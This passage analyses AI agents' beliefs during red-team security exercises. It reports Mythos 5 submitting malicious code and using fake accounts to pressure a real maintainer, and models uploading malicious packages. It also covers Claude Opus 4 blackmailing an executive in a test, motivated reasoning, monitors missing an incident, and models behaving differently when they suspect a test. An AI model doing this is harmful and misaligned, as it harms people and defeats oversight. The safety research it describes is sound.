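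UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. This task was more social than the other two because the model was dealing with a person, though that person didn't know what the model was and couldn't correct it.

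During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute was still unsure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The model may have thought the maintainer was simulated, it may have thought the maintainer was real and continued anyway, or it may have had no settled view.

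In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by changing the evidence. When an agent's text grows too long, the program has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. Some copies of the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of their actions. The researchers asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

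With about four additions, the copies answering questions began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. The copies doing the task attacked just as often as before, and every one of them went on with the attack even with all 16 additions.

The working copies probably noticed the new information, unlike a rat that fails to register that its food has changed in value. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so the copies were generally reading the summary and could act on it. They usually refrained from attacking when explicitly told not to, but not when given evidence that a real person would suffer.

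Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Three readings of the attack

| What the researchers found | It thought the maintainer was simulated | It thought the maintainer was real and went on | It had no settled view |
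|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the maintainer was real didn't lower the attack rate | Surprising, unless it dismissed the evidence | Expected | Expected, if its plan didn't depend on the answer |
| Copies said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person | Surprising, unless the question changed their view | Expected | Expected, since the question made them work out an answer |
| It often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated | Expected, if its belief was biased | Expected only if it had a motive to misstate its view | Expected, if it needed a justification only when the subject came up |

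One of the bad reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it favours neither conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 gave more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, so the cause was probably not a lack of ability. Every invalid justification they found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

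People who reason this way often come to believe their conclusion, so the bias alone doesn't refute the first reading. A gambler can sincerely believe that his luck is about to change, but if he bets just as much after admitting that the odds are against him, that belief no longer explains the size of his bets. Similarly, List's condition for a difference-making cause is met only if the model would have held back had it not thought the maintainer was simulated. The experiment gives little sign that it would have. A defender of the first reading can answer that the working copies still thought the maintainer was simulated even when the copies answering questions did not. Some working copies did keep calling the maintainer simulated after the summary had ruled it out.

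Further evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other security exercises. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but several times, when it met signs that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work either way. An agent with such a plan can act without settling whether its surroundings are real.

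In that incident, clearer evidence again made little difference to what the model did, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. That is hard to reconcile with the view that it knew all along and didn't care. Other findings suggest that it wasn't innocently keeping an open mind either. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result on its own, they were much more likely to see signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. Copies were also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see their answers, and measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

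Taken together, the evidence best supports the third reading. Mythos 5 probably had no stable belief about the maintainer that guided the attack, though it could produce an answer either way. The standards of belief reach this result by different routes:

- For an interpretationist, "it thought the maintainer was simulated" fails because it predicts that good evidence to the contrary will stop the attack.
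- On Stalnaker's account, the attack would have served the model's goal whether or not the maintainer was real, so it reveals a belief about neither.
- Schwitzgebel would call it an in-between case, since the model's dispositions to speak and to act came apart.
- A representationalist could still find a hidden belief inside the model, but the internal evidence so far is weak and comes from the other incident.

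The model may also have *accepted*, in Bratman's sense, that the maintainer was simulated, treating it as true for the purposes of the task. In practice, this differs little from the third reading, and it would explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, despite having no new evidence.

None of this excuses what the model did. A hunter who shoots at a movement in the bushes is reckless because he has not settled whether it is a deer or a person.

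### Cases where a belief explains more

The same assessment describes two other models whose beliefs explain their actions better. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its assumption about permission therefore affected how often it attacked, and an operator could have prevented many of the attacks by correcting that assumption.

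An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Later it realised its mistake and stopped attacking at once. This looks like a false belief that was later corrected. But when Anthropic reran the model from several points in the run, it usually went on attacking. The single run supports the claim that the model stopped that time because it had changed its mind, but not the prediction that it will stop whenever it learns the truth.

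Mythos 5 also had beliefs that guided it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs. In the others, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to get an account, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly held back because of the harm or the limits of the exercise, according to the reasons it gave. Mythos 5 evidently kept track of which routes were closed and changed its plans accordingly. Someone who denies that it had a settled view about the maintainer can still accept that it had many beliefs about the task.

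Reports of these incidents often skip such distinctions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the environment lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it". Anthropic had given much the same explanation in July but withdrew it in September, writing that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

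### Sorting runs by what the model says about being tested

Researchers who want to know whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested often sort its runs by what it said about being tested. A well-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025. It put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

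The figures are some evidence that Opus 4 blackmailed people because it believed the situation was real. But the model made its statements about the situation in the same runs as its decisions, so the decisions could have influenced the statements instead. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 400 of 1,000 runs, and its beliefs about the situation have no effect on this. Suppose it also often explains restraint by saying "this is a test". It says so in 300 of the 600 runs without blackmail, but in only 20 of the 400 runs with it, and in all other runs it says that the situation is real. The blackmail rate is then 20 in 320, or about 6%, in the runs where it mentions a test, and 380 in 680, or about 56%, in the rest. These rates are close to the published ones, even though the model's beliefs made no difference. Nobody has shown that Opus 4 worked like this, but sorting the runs by what the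 model said can't rule it out.

"It is a test" can also mean two things with opposite effects. A model that thinks its target is simulated may conclude that an attack will hurt nobody, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may conclude that it should behave well. Mythos 5 talked about personas when it attacked, and Opus 4 talked about a test when it showed restraint, so researchers have to record the two kinds of statement separately.

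Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's silence about a suspicion is not reliable evidence that it has none. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. Some of those copies may have suspected a test during the exercise, and others may have worked it out from the question. A suspicion could have affected what the model did in fewer than 2% of runs, or in somewhere between 2% and 45%.

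Anthropic has had similar trouble with Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the police tip. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it held back the full results of its blackmail tests because the model so often said it was in a test, and probably thought so in other runs without saying it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the later Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

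This difficulty affects how people interpret improvements in the models' behaviour. Anthropic reports substantial improvement on the original blackmail tests. In the 2026 exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the newer models recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from this awareness.

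Discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would not solve the problem. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said that the results of its actions were fabricated, so discarding those runs would leave only a small and unusual set. The model was right, because the simulator had made up the results, but the attacks it carried out in 32% of runs were still outside its instructions. The institute advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

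It is better for researchers to randomly assign the evidence each copy receives, as they can with the additions to the summary. The groups then differ only in what the researchers told them, so any difference in behaviour must come from that. A model could still disbelieve the evidence, so it helps to ask other copies what they think of it.

### What the programmer knew

Courts have had to apply legal rules that depend on knowledge to cases where a program acted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange without proper market prices. B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, a defence that depends on what the other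 side knew about the mistake.

No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, rather than asking what the trading program knew. They asked whether he had realised that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept such a price, and found that he had not. He had set the price as a fallback in case the program ran short of market data. Quoine therefore lost on this point. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

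The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. The rule "if there is no market price, ask for ten bitcoin" predicts what B2C2's program did, so attributing a belief to the program would add nothing. The price came from a person who could explain why he chose it. Nobody chose Mythos 5's actions in this way. Its developers had no beliefs about the maintainer, so asking what they knew would not explain why Mythos 5 attacked.

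In the later case of *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ruled without addressing the question of knowledge. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care that the information was accurate. We can ask the same question about the police tip without deciding what Haiku believed: did Anthropic take reasonable care when it sent a model to randomly selected websites with instructions that let it submit forms?
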